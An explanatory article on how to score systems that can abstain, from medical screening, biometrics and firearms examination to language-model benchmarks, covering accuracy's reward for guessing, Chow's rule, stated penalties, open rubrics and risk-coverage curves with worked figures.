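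The researchers ran a worst-case analysis only for the 40 patients who lacked a reference diagnosis. Assuming that the system was wrong about all 40 lowered sensitivity to 80.7%. Nearly half of the 73 patients missing from the main analysis had a clouded lens or one that readers couldn't grade, compared with a tenth of the 819 patients included.

The last row of the table shows why counting every non-answer as a failure can be too harsh. The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, says that a patient with no result may have sight-threatening disease and that clinics should retest or refer them immediately. If the clinic refers all 33 patients without a result, the ten with the disease get the same referral as if the system had detected it, and the other 23 get unnecessary appointments.

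A later version of IDx-DR shows what the usual figures can miss. Innolitics also summarizes a 2022 FDA file that compares it with the earlier version on 850 participants from the same trial.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.37% | 87.69% |
| Specificity | 89.53% | 90.07% |
| Share of patients with a result | 96.35% | 95.18% |
| Right results (calculated) | 729 | 724 |
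| Wrong results (calculated) | 90 | 85 |
| Overall accuracy (calculated) | 85.8% | 85.2% |

The newer version has better sensitivity and specificity. It gave a wrong result to five fewer patients, so many clinics would reasonably prefer it. But it also gave a correct result to five fewer, so someone who counts every non-answer as a failure would have to call it slightly worse.

### Failed captures in biometric tests

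Fingerprint readers and face scanners sometimes fail to capture a usable sample. ISO/IEC 19795-1 (2021), an international testing standard, requires testers to record every attempt, including these failures. Testers may exclude data only for causes they set in advance, independently of the comparison scores. The standard also warns that some vendors' software records an attempt only when it ends in a match, which would badly understate the errors.

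For a system that allows one attempt, such as a fingerprint lock on an office door, the formula is:

False reject rate = FTAR + FNMR × (1 − FTAR)

The failure-to-acquire rate (FTAR) is the share of attempts that yield no usable sample. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of completed comparisons in which the system fails to recognize the right person. If 5% of attempts yield no usable sample and 2% of completed comparisons are false non-matches, the false reject rate is 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95, or 6.9%.

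Suppose the vendor makes the reader reject more poor-quality prints, so that FTAR rises to 10% and FNMR falls to 1%. The vendor could truthfully claim to have halved the matching error rate, but the false reject rate would be 10.9% and more employees would be stuck outside. ISO/IEC also describe a generalized rate that includes people who can't register a fingerprint at all. If 3% of employees couldn't, the original reader's rate would rise from 6.9% to 9.7%.

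For impostors, though, a failed capture gives the right outcome, because someone whose finger won't scan stays outside. So failed captures lower the false accept rate, which is the false match rate (the share of completed comparisons in which the system wrongly matches two people) multiplied by 1 − FTAR. A broken reader would have a false reject rate of 100% and a false accept rate of zero.

For this reason the standard requires testers to report the two rates together, at the same settings. Reporting both also discourages guessing. A vendor could reduce false rejections by treating every smudged print as a match, but the false accept rate would rise. Overall accuracy has no second figure alongside it that would reveal this kind of guessing.

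### Inconclusive results in firearms examination

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether a particular gun fired them. They may call a pair an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or inconclusive. Judges in many US courts consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, so how inconclusive results are counted can affect that decision.

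Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) tested 173 volunteer examiners in a study for the FBI, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*. On bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 false identifications and 961 correct eliminations, and called 1,861 pairs inconclusive. On bullets from the same gun, they made 1,076 correct identifications and 41 false eliminations, and called 288 pairs inconclusive. The table gives the error rates under each treatment of inconclusives.

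| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Bullets, different guns | Bullets, same gun | Cartridge cases, different guns | Cartridge cases, same gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Excluded | 2.0% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Wrong | 66.2% | 23.4% | 51.5% | 25.6% |

The researchers' own figures are close to those in the top row because they kept inconclusive results in the denominator but never counted them as errors. They dropped 73 bullet comparisons for other reasons, such as a missing decision. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) published the same headline error rates in a journal article, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*.

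Albright and Scurich (2024), in *A call for open science in forensics*, call low error rates of this kind circular, because examiners do well on the comparisons they find easy enough to judge. They note that prosecutors have used the study's figures to get firearms evidence admitted. They describe the rates as based only on definite decisions, but the published method also counts inconclusive results in the total, which makes the rates lower. Excluding those results would almost triple the false-positive rate for bullets.

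Chumbley and colleagues defend "inconclusive" as the proper finding when a bullet carries too few marks to support a conclusion. They add that the examiners didn't have the gun, and that many laboratories forbid an elimination without it. Examiners called 65% of the bullet pairs from different guns inconclusive but only 20% of those from the same gun, which is consistent with that explanation. Still, a suspect whose gun didn't fire the bullet needs an elimination, and "inconclusive" leaves him under suspicion.

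A harder task can also produce more inconclusive results with little change in the error rate, so readers who see only the error rate can miss the difficulty. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023) compared examiners' decisions on two models of gun. When both cartridge cases came from the same gun, the rate of inconclusive decisions was 11.7 percentage points higher for Berettas than for HiPoints, but the rate of false eliminations differed by only 0.2 points.

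The bottom row of the table has the opposite problem. A reader could take its 66% error rate to mean that examiners routinely tie bullets to the wrong gun, when they did so in 20 of 2,842 comparisons. A jury that has heard an identification needs to know the share of identifications that were wrong. For bullets this was 20 out of 1,096, or 1.8%, in a test where about a third of the pairs matched.

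### The proof that guessing pays

The main objection to overall accuracy is that it rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in *Nature* from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading. They assume that each response scores one or zero, that an abstention always scores zero, and that some other response would score one. The proof is short:

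1. An abstention scores zero whatever the right answer is, so its expected score is zero.
2. The system may not know which response is right, but at least one response must be. The probabilities it gives to each response being right therefore add up to at least one.
3. The number of possible responses is finite, so at least one of them has a probability above zero.
4. The expected score of a response is its probability of being right, so giving that response beats abstaining.

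A system without information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing would produce about 3 right answers and 997 wrong ones, and overall accuracy would reflect only the 3.

The incentive to guess can be much larger when a guess is better than random. In the FBI study, examiners gave the right definite answer on 48% of bullet comparisons. If they had changed every inconclusive result to an elimination, they would have been right on 92%, because most of those pairs came from different guns. They would also have wrongly eliminated 329 matching pairs instead of 41. A test that counted "inconclusive" as wrong would reward examiners for working this way, even though no court would want them to.

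The proof doesn't apply to unanswerable questions if the test marks "unknown" as correct. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions describes two people of different religions running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right response is that nobody can tell from the description.

The proof also covers only which strategy earns the highest score, not how strongly developers respond to that incentive. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do respond, because they use scores throughout development to choose data, algorithms and models. That is plausible, but developers can resist the incentive, since GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of SimpleQA even though this lowered its accuracy.

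### The review of ten evaluations

Kalai and colleagues reviewed the tests behind four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common this incentive is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests and share three of them. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each use their own test.

| Evaluation | Leaderboard | Basis of the score | Credit for "I don't know" |
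|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | HELM and Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| GPQA | HELM and Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | HELM and Open LLM | Whether the text follows instructions | Almost none |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | HELM | Ten-point rating by a language model | Some |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
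| MATH, level 5 | Open LLM | Accuracy | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | Accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | Whether the code fix is correct | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Its own | Accuracy | None |

Even WildBench, the exception, may favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A grader who followed them literally could rate a partly invented answer above an honest "I don't know".

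The review supports the claim that popular leaderboards rarely rewarded abstention in 2025. But it covers only ten tests, and abstention doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. IFEval, for example, tests whether a system's text follows stated rules, such as using no commas, so the system has little reason to say it doesn't know. Leaderboards have also changed a little since then. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and Artificial Analysis now gives the hallucination rate a small weight in its Intelligence Index.

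Kalai and colleagues also note that Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error alongside accuracy. They don't accept it as a measure of hallucination, because a system that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero. A user who ignored the stated confidence would still be misled every time.

### Asking for a best guess

Supporters of overall accuracy can reply that a test of ability may reasonably ask for a best guess. A school exam with no penalty for wrong answers does this, and nobody considers students dishonest for guessing. The examiner wants to know how much they can get right, which is a separate question from how readily they admit ignorance outside the exam.

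According to this reply, the mistake is scoring a system as if it had been told to guess when it hadn't. Kalai and colleagues, who want tests to state their scoring rules in the prompt, agree with much of this. They say a test measures ordinary accuracy when it gives credit only for correct answers and tells the system to guess if unsure. They ran SimpleQA on two models with and without such an instruction.

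| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini led by 4.6 points without the instruction, but GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 points with it. The original ranking came from a difference in how often the models guessed, and it was wrong as a comparison of their knowledge. The instruction removes the main unfairness in using accuracy to compare abilities, because when both models answer nearly everything, their coverage is almost the same and the more accurate model also gives fewer wrong answers.

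GPT-5-mini's right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, almost ten more wrong answers for each additional right one. That trade makes sense only when answers are easy to check, as they are for a programmer whose automated tests can reject nine bad fixes and keep the one that works.

Luck also inflates best-guess scores on multiple-choice tests. A system that can correctly answer 40% of the questions without guessing, and picks at random among four options on the rest, would score 55% on average, with 15 of those points coming from luck. Open-ended tests such as SimpleQA have much less of this problem, because a random guess is almost never right.

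A best-guess score describes a system only when it is told to guess, an instruction most users never give. GPT-5-mini answered 77% of the questions wrongly with that instruction and 21% without it, so a company planning to offer it to customers would learn more about their experience from the 21%.

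## The view that wrong answers and abstentions should have a stated price

A company that prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer still has to decide how much worse the wrong answer is. Its assistant should answer almost everything if a wrong answer is only slightly worse, but only when it is nearly certain if a wrong answer is much worse. Supporters of a stated price want evaluators to put a number on that difference, publish it before the test and use it to score every system.

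### Chow's rule

The idea comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow asked in 1957 when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. The later paper *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits his 1970 paper with the cost-based model of abstention.

Under Chow's rule, a system abstains when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for an abstention. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, that is, when p is greater than 1 − c. The total penalty is the sum over all cases, so choosing the option with the lower expected penalty in each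 case also gives the lowest expected total.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two possible labels and an abstention cost of c = 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Only the probability's position relative to these thresholds matters, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c were 0.5 or more, the system would never need to abstain, because the more likely label always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

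### From a penalty to a threshold

Test scores usually award points instead of charging costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p), and answering beats abstaining when this is above zero:

1. p − L(1 − p) > 0
2. p(1 + L) > L
3. p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side of the last line is the confidence threshold, t. An evaluator who sets the penalty therefore also sets how confident every system should be before it answers.

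| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A penalty of 1/3 suits a multiple-choice exam with four options, because a random guess then has an expected score of zero. It also corrects a best-guess score for lucky guesses. The system that knew 40% of the answers but scored 55% by guessing would get 55 − 45/3, or 40. As OpenAI notes, some standardized tests have long deducted marks for wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks.

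Those two approaches are equivalent. Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of L creates the same incentives as a credit of t for abstaining, and Terven and colleagues use a third version with smaller numbers. At L = 3 the three look like this:

| Version | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for wrong answers | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

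All three versions rank systems in the same order on the same questions. The credit for abstaining is the easiest to explain in a prompt, since a system that gets 75% credit for abstaining should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. In the third version, the average score equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − t), so a system scores above zero only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds the threshold t. If the share is lower, the system would have scored higher by never answering.

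### The prices hidden in familiar scores

Zhang and colleagues note that any single score over all questions gives an abstention some value, so an evaluator who leaves out the penalty still sets one implicitly. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of an abstention is the threshold t, so familiar scores are all versions of the same formula with different penalties.

| Score | Value of an abstention | Penalty (L) | When answering beats abstaining |
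|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0 | 0 | At any chance of being right |
| Net score | 0.5 | 1 | Above 50% confidence |
| One minus generalized risk | 1 | Infinite | Never |

Ranking systems by accuracy means setting the penalty for a wrong answer at zero, usually without giving a reason. Ranking them by the share of all questions answered wrongly is the opposite extreme, under which even a system that is 99.9% sure should abstain. Few users want either, which is a good argument for at least stating the penalty.

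Selective risk ignores abstentions, so it sets no fixed penalty for a wrong answer relative to an abstention. Giving one more answer improves it only if that answer is more likely to be right than the system's answers so far, which means more accurate systems face a stricter threshold for answering. For example, adding an answer with a 90% chance of being right would worsen the selective risk of a system that is right on 95% of its answers, while adding one with a 50% chance would improve the selective risk of a system that is right on 40%.

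#### c@1 and effective reliability

Researchers had proposed scores that credit abstention well before the current debate about language models. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, introduced c@1 for question answering. It gives each unanswered question partial credit equal to the system's overall accuracy:

c@1 = (C + A × C/N) / N

On the SimpleQA counts, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 0.22 + 0.52 × 0.22, or 33%, and o4-mini scores 24%, so the measure reverses their ranking by accuracy. A system that always abstains scores zero because it has no accuracy to extend to the unanswered questions.

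But c@1 also implies a penalty for wrong answers, and that penalty differs between systems. Withholding an answer raises the score only if the answer's chance of being right is below C/(N + A), where N is the number of questions and C and A are the system's other right answers and abstentions. For gpt-5-thinking-mini this threshold is about 14%, equivalent to a penalty of only 0.17. For a system that answers everything and gets 80% right, the threshold is 80%, equivalent to a penalty of 4. c@1 therefore penalizes the same wrong answer far more when it comes from an accurate system than from an inaccurate one, although a user who believed it would suffer the same harm.

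Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, proposed effective reliability for systems that answer questions about images. The evaluator chooses the cost of a wrong answer, and abstentions score zero. If answers are simply right or wrong, the formula is:

Effective reliability = (C − L × W) / N

The net score is the special case with L = 1. Unlike c@1, effective reliability applies the same penalty to every system, and the evaluator can raise that penalty.

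A high penalty for wrong answers can force even a fairly accurate model to abstain on most questions. The best models that Whitehead and colleagues tested had an accuracy above 70%, but they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions when only 1% of answers were allowed to be wrong and the models' own probabilities determined which answers to withhold. A system also needs a 1% selective risk to break even at L = 99, so at that penalty these models would have to decline more than nine questions in ten just to match the score of a model that never answers.

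### The break-even price

Readers can use the published counts to calculate the penalty at which the ranking of two systems changes. If one system gives more right answers and more wrong ones, that penalty is its extra right answers divided by its extra wrong ones. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones per hundred questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, so the two tie at L = 2/49, or about 0.04.

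| Penalty (L) | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

*Points per 100 questions*

A penalty of 0.04 corresponds to a threshold of about 4%, so the older model is the better choice only for someone who wants an answer even when it has less than a 4% chance of being right. The penalty depends on the run, and it is about 0.08 with the counts from Kalai and colleagues' own run of SimpleQA, but nobody needs an exact penalty to choose between these two models.

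For other pairs, the penalty for wrong answers determines which system scores higher. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon tie on AA-Omniscience at a penalty of about 0.54, a value that reasonable people could argue over. The two versions of the IDx-DR retina test tie at exactly 1, because the older version gave five more right results and five more wrong ones. An evaluator who saw such results before choosing a penalty could pick the winner, so the penalty has to be set before the results are seen.

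The penalty for a wrong answer must be below 0.85 for the newer model to beat a system that always abstains, and below 0.32 for the older one. Either model might still be useful at higher penalties, because OpenAI didn't tell the models about any penalty in its test, and they might have answered fewer questions if it had.

However, Zhang and colleagues warn that a better score at a given price doesn't prove better judgment. If gpt-5-thinking-mini withheld a random half of its answers, its score at L = 3 would rise from −56 to about −28, though it would have shown no judgment about which answers to withhold. A user who does face that price would still benefit, because they would receive fewer wrong answers.

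### Open rubrics

In most tests with penalties, the evaluator applies the penalty afterwards without mentioning it in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for questions whose prompts include the scoring rule. Under the net score, for instance, the prompt would include the one-point penalty for a wrong answer and an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be right.

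A model that receives no scoring rule has no information about whether the test rewards guessing. If it performs well under several stated penalties, the results demonstrate both its knowledge and its ability to adjust how often it abstains.

#### The consistency-check experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to find out whether different ways of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces false answers. They chose a simple consistency check:

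1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

The researchers asked the questions first without a rubric, then with one that gave a credit of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. For a more precise comparison, they scored each model without the check by averaging over the two answers the check used. They ran the models on default settings and didn't adjust for cost, so the results are better for judging the check than for ranking the models.

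The table gives the average scores for the two lower penalties. In the "no rubric" columns, the researchers applied the penalty without telling the model.

| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Stated rubric, L = 0 | Stated rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
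| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column shows plain accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out. With a stated rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.71 to 0.73 at L = 0 and from 0.46 to 0.55 at L = 1. All 16 differences in the table between a model with and without the check were statistically significant.

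Both "no rubric" columns contain scores for the same answers, so subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which shows what the check did in practice.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Break-even penalty for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.4 |
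| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.3 |

The check cut wrong answers by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two thirds for the other models. Leaving aside the expense of calling the model three times instead of once, it would be worth using for anyone who sets the penalty for a wrong answer above about 0.5.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check. Their results support this, but the penalty contributed more than stating it did. At L = 1, the check improved all four scores even when the models hadn't seen the rule. Stating the rubric reversed the check's effect on scores only at L = 0, where the researchers used a different procedure. The rubric there told the models never to abstain, so each model picked the better of its two answers instead of withholding them. The gain of one or two points at L = 0 therefore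 comes from a second attempt at the question and isn't evidence about abstention.

Stating the rule had a large effect of its own on some models. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt included the rubric, about as much as it gained from the consistency check without the rubric. GPT-5 gained 13 points from the rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7, and Gemini 3 Pro gained 3.

The models did much worse at the higher penalties. Without the check, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at L = 3 were right, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. A model could also score below zero if it judged its chances correctly but didn't follow the instruction,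 and the two faults would need different remedies.

### Who sets the price

An open rubric shows the penalty for a wrong answer but gives no basis for choosing its size. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. Any penalty above zero, whether 0.01 or 99, fits that ranking.

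Some organizations could work out the price from their own costs. Suppose a support desk pays $5 each time its assistant passes a question to staff, loses $45 each time a customer acts on a wrong answer, and loses nothing on a right answer. In Chow's terms, an abstention costs 5/45 as much as an error, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 89% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 8. If a wrong answer cost only $10, the threshold would fall to 50%.

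*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this calculation. The user assigns a value to each of four outcomes: trusting a right output, trusting a wrong one, rejecting a right one and rejecting a wrong one. The threshold is the benefit of rejecting a wrong output divided by the sum of that benefit and the benefit of trusting a right one. With values of 1, −L, 0 and 0, the threshold is again L/(1 + L).

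They contrast an agent that trades shares, where the user might require 90% confidence, with a summary of scientific papers for a course project, where 50% might be enough. Suppose a tool gives every right output a confidence of 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25. It makes no mistakes at the 50% threshold but rejects every output at 90%, so no single set of penalties for wrong answers and abstentions would give both users an accurate picture of it.

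For this reason, Subramani and colleagues score confidence estimates over the whole range of thresholds and also report low, medium and high thresholds separately. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the probabilities that six models assigned to their own outputs scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 at low thresholds but 0.54 at high ones. A benchmark that penalized wrong answers lightly would have made those probabilities look like a much better guide than they are when the penalty is heavy.

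The penalties for wrong answers and abstentions can differ from question to question as well as from user to user. Kalai and colleagues, for example, compare making up the meaning of an acronym with making up the weight limit of an elevator. The theory allows for this variation, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for abstaining depends on the case. Setting and defending penalties for each of thousands of questions would be difficult in practice. A single penalty per question also treats all wrong answers to it alike, although overstating an elevator's limit is far more dangerous than understating it.

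When nobody knows how harmful wrong answers and abstentions are, some researchers limit how often a system may abstain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that works within such limits. This avoids making up a figure for the harm, but whoever sets the limits still has to judge how many unanswered cases are acceptable.

For a general benchmark, the most workable choice is probably to report a score at each of a few fixed penalties for wrong answers, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9. A programmer whose tests catch bad code can then use the score at a penalty of 0, and a clinic can use the score at 9. They may well choose different models, and an average of the four scores would not show why.

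### When the system misjudges its chances

Chow's rule gives the lowest expected cost only if the system's confidence matches the true probability that it is right. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that an answer is right when the real chance is 60%. At L = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the model answers. Its estimate implies an average gain of 0.2 points, but it loses 0.6 points on average.

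*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of cases. Separate thresholds can help if a system is, for example, overconfident about law and underconfident about geography, but not if its confidence score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

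Terven and colleagues also distinguish between having an incentive and knowing how likely an answer is to be correct. They trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release at thresholds of 65% and 85%. On NQ-Open, one of their two question sets, the component scored higher than a simpler filter but lower than a system that always abstains.

The poor scores correctly reflect that the answers weren't reliable enough for the stakes, so they aren't a reason to reject stated penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. But a new scoring rule can achieve only a limited amount on its own, because it gives developers a reason to improve a model's judgment of its own answers without giving them a way to do it.

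### Users who don't state a price

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use, because users rarely put a confidence threshold in their prompts. For example, a user who asks for an elevator's weight limit doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could do well on every test with a stated rubric and still guess when nobody has mentioned a penalty.

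A company that builds a product can partly solve this by stating the threshold in the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. This works best for a narrow product such as a tax helpline, where most mistakes have similar consequences. A single threshold would make a general assistant too cautious with questions about acronyms or too careless with questions about elevators.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests without a stated rubric could cover this case if evaluators scored each question according to its context. Such a test would measure whether a model can recognize, without being told, that a mistake would be serious. But the evaluator would again have to decide how serious each mistake is, which open rubrics were meant to avoid. The model could then lose points because its estimate of the penalty differed from the evaluator's unstated one.

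## The view that the whole trade-off between risk and coverage should be reported

Supporters of this view want evaluators to report a system's selective risk at every level of coverage, from answering only the case it is surest of to answering every case. The published results would then apply to any penalty a user has in mind, so the evaluator wouldn't need to know it.

The main argument is that no single threshold suits every user, just as no single penalty does. A company can also change its confidence threshold after launch without retraining the model, so a score at one threshold may apply to a setting that nobody uses.

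In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue for reporting the whole trade-off on scientific questions, where a wrong conclusion can do more harm than none. They tested six language models on two sets of scientific claims and biomedical questions. Accuracy differed only modestly between the models, but withholding low-confidence answers cut the error rate substantially at moderate coverage. They penalise endorsing a false claim more than rejecting a true one, and they don't penalise abstaining. A system that never answered would therefore incur no penalty, so they aim for the lowest selective risk at a given coverage.

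A reader who has set a penalty for wrong answers can still use the full results to find the coverage with the best score. The table shows that coverage at each penalty for the ten invented cases used earlier, where the answers at confidence ranks 3, 7, 9 and 10 are wrong.

| Penalty (L) | Best coverage | Score (right answers minus L × wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% to 100% | 6 |
| 1 | 60% or 80% | 4 |
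| 3 | 20% or 60% | 2 |
| 9 | 20% | 2 |

These scores slightly overstate performance, because the best coverage was chosen on the same ten cases used to compute them. A user should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the score on another.

### Drawing the risk-coverage curve

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, credit the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks in 2017, and Zhang and colleagues adopt their protocol for language models. An evaluator draws the curve in four steps:

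1. Have the system answer every case and give each answer a confidence score.
2. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
3. For each k from 1 to N, count the wrong answers among the top k and divide by k. The result is the selective risk at a coverage of k/N.
4. Plot these N values against coverage.

The evaluator also needs a rule for ties, because no threshold can separate two answers with the same confidence. Zhang and colleagues break ties at random.

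People usually summarize the curve in one of three ways. Risk at fixed coverage is the height of the curve at a chosen coverage, such as 20% at half coverage in the ten cases. Coverage at fixed risk is the share of cases the system can answer without exceeding a chosen selective risk, such as 60% of the cases at a limit of 20%.

Coverage at fixed risk can be ambiguous, because the curve may cross the risk limit more than once. If the limit is 25%, the ten-case system first exceeds it at 30% coverage, where its risk is 33%, but its risk is back at 25% at 80% coverage. An evaluator who stopped at the first breach would report a coverage of 20%, while one who looked for the highest acceptable coverage would report 80%.

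The third summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average of the N selective risks:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here Rₖ is the selective risk when the system gives its k most confident answers. For the ten cases the AURC is 0.22. It would be about 0.40, the overall error rate, if the confidence scores carried no information, and 0.11 if every right answer ranked above every wrong one.

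In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report AURC together with accuracy at three coverages. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on questions that require combining several facts, and varied what the training rewarded. The table gives average results on two test sets of such questions.

| Training reward | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 25% | Accuracy at 50% |
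|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 40.6% | 37.8% |
| Right answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Right answers and calibration | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Ranking right answers above wrong ones | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 63.2% | 57.2% |

The model trained only for right answers was hardly more accurate on its most confident tenth of answers than on its most confident half, so raising its threshold would barely improve accuracy. The calibrated model had by far the lowest calibration error but a worse AURC than the model trained on ranking. A reader who used calibration error to judge which model's threshold works best would therefore choose the wrong model.

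### Confident errors under AURC and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives too much weight to a system's most confident errors. Suppose two systems each answer ten cases and get two wrong. System P's errors are at confidence ranks 1 and 10, and system Q's are at ranks 5 and 6.

| Coverage | P: selective risk | Q: selective risk | P: generalized risk | Q: generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
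| 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% | 10% | 20% |
| 70% | 14% | 29% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 13% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% | 10% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 30% | 15% | 11% | 11% |

Averaging each system's selective risks gives its AURC, which is 0.30 for P and 0.15 for the other system. P's is twice as high, although both systems are right on eight cases and their confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones equally well. For each system, the right answer has the higher score in 8 of the 16 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

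Nearly all of P's AURC comes from its most confident error. An error at rank t adds 1/t to the selective risk when the system gives t answers, 1/(t + 1) when it gives t + 1, and so on. Averaged over the ten coverages, the error at rank 1 contributes 0.29 and the one at rank 10 contributes 0.01.

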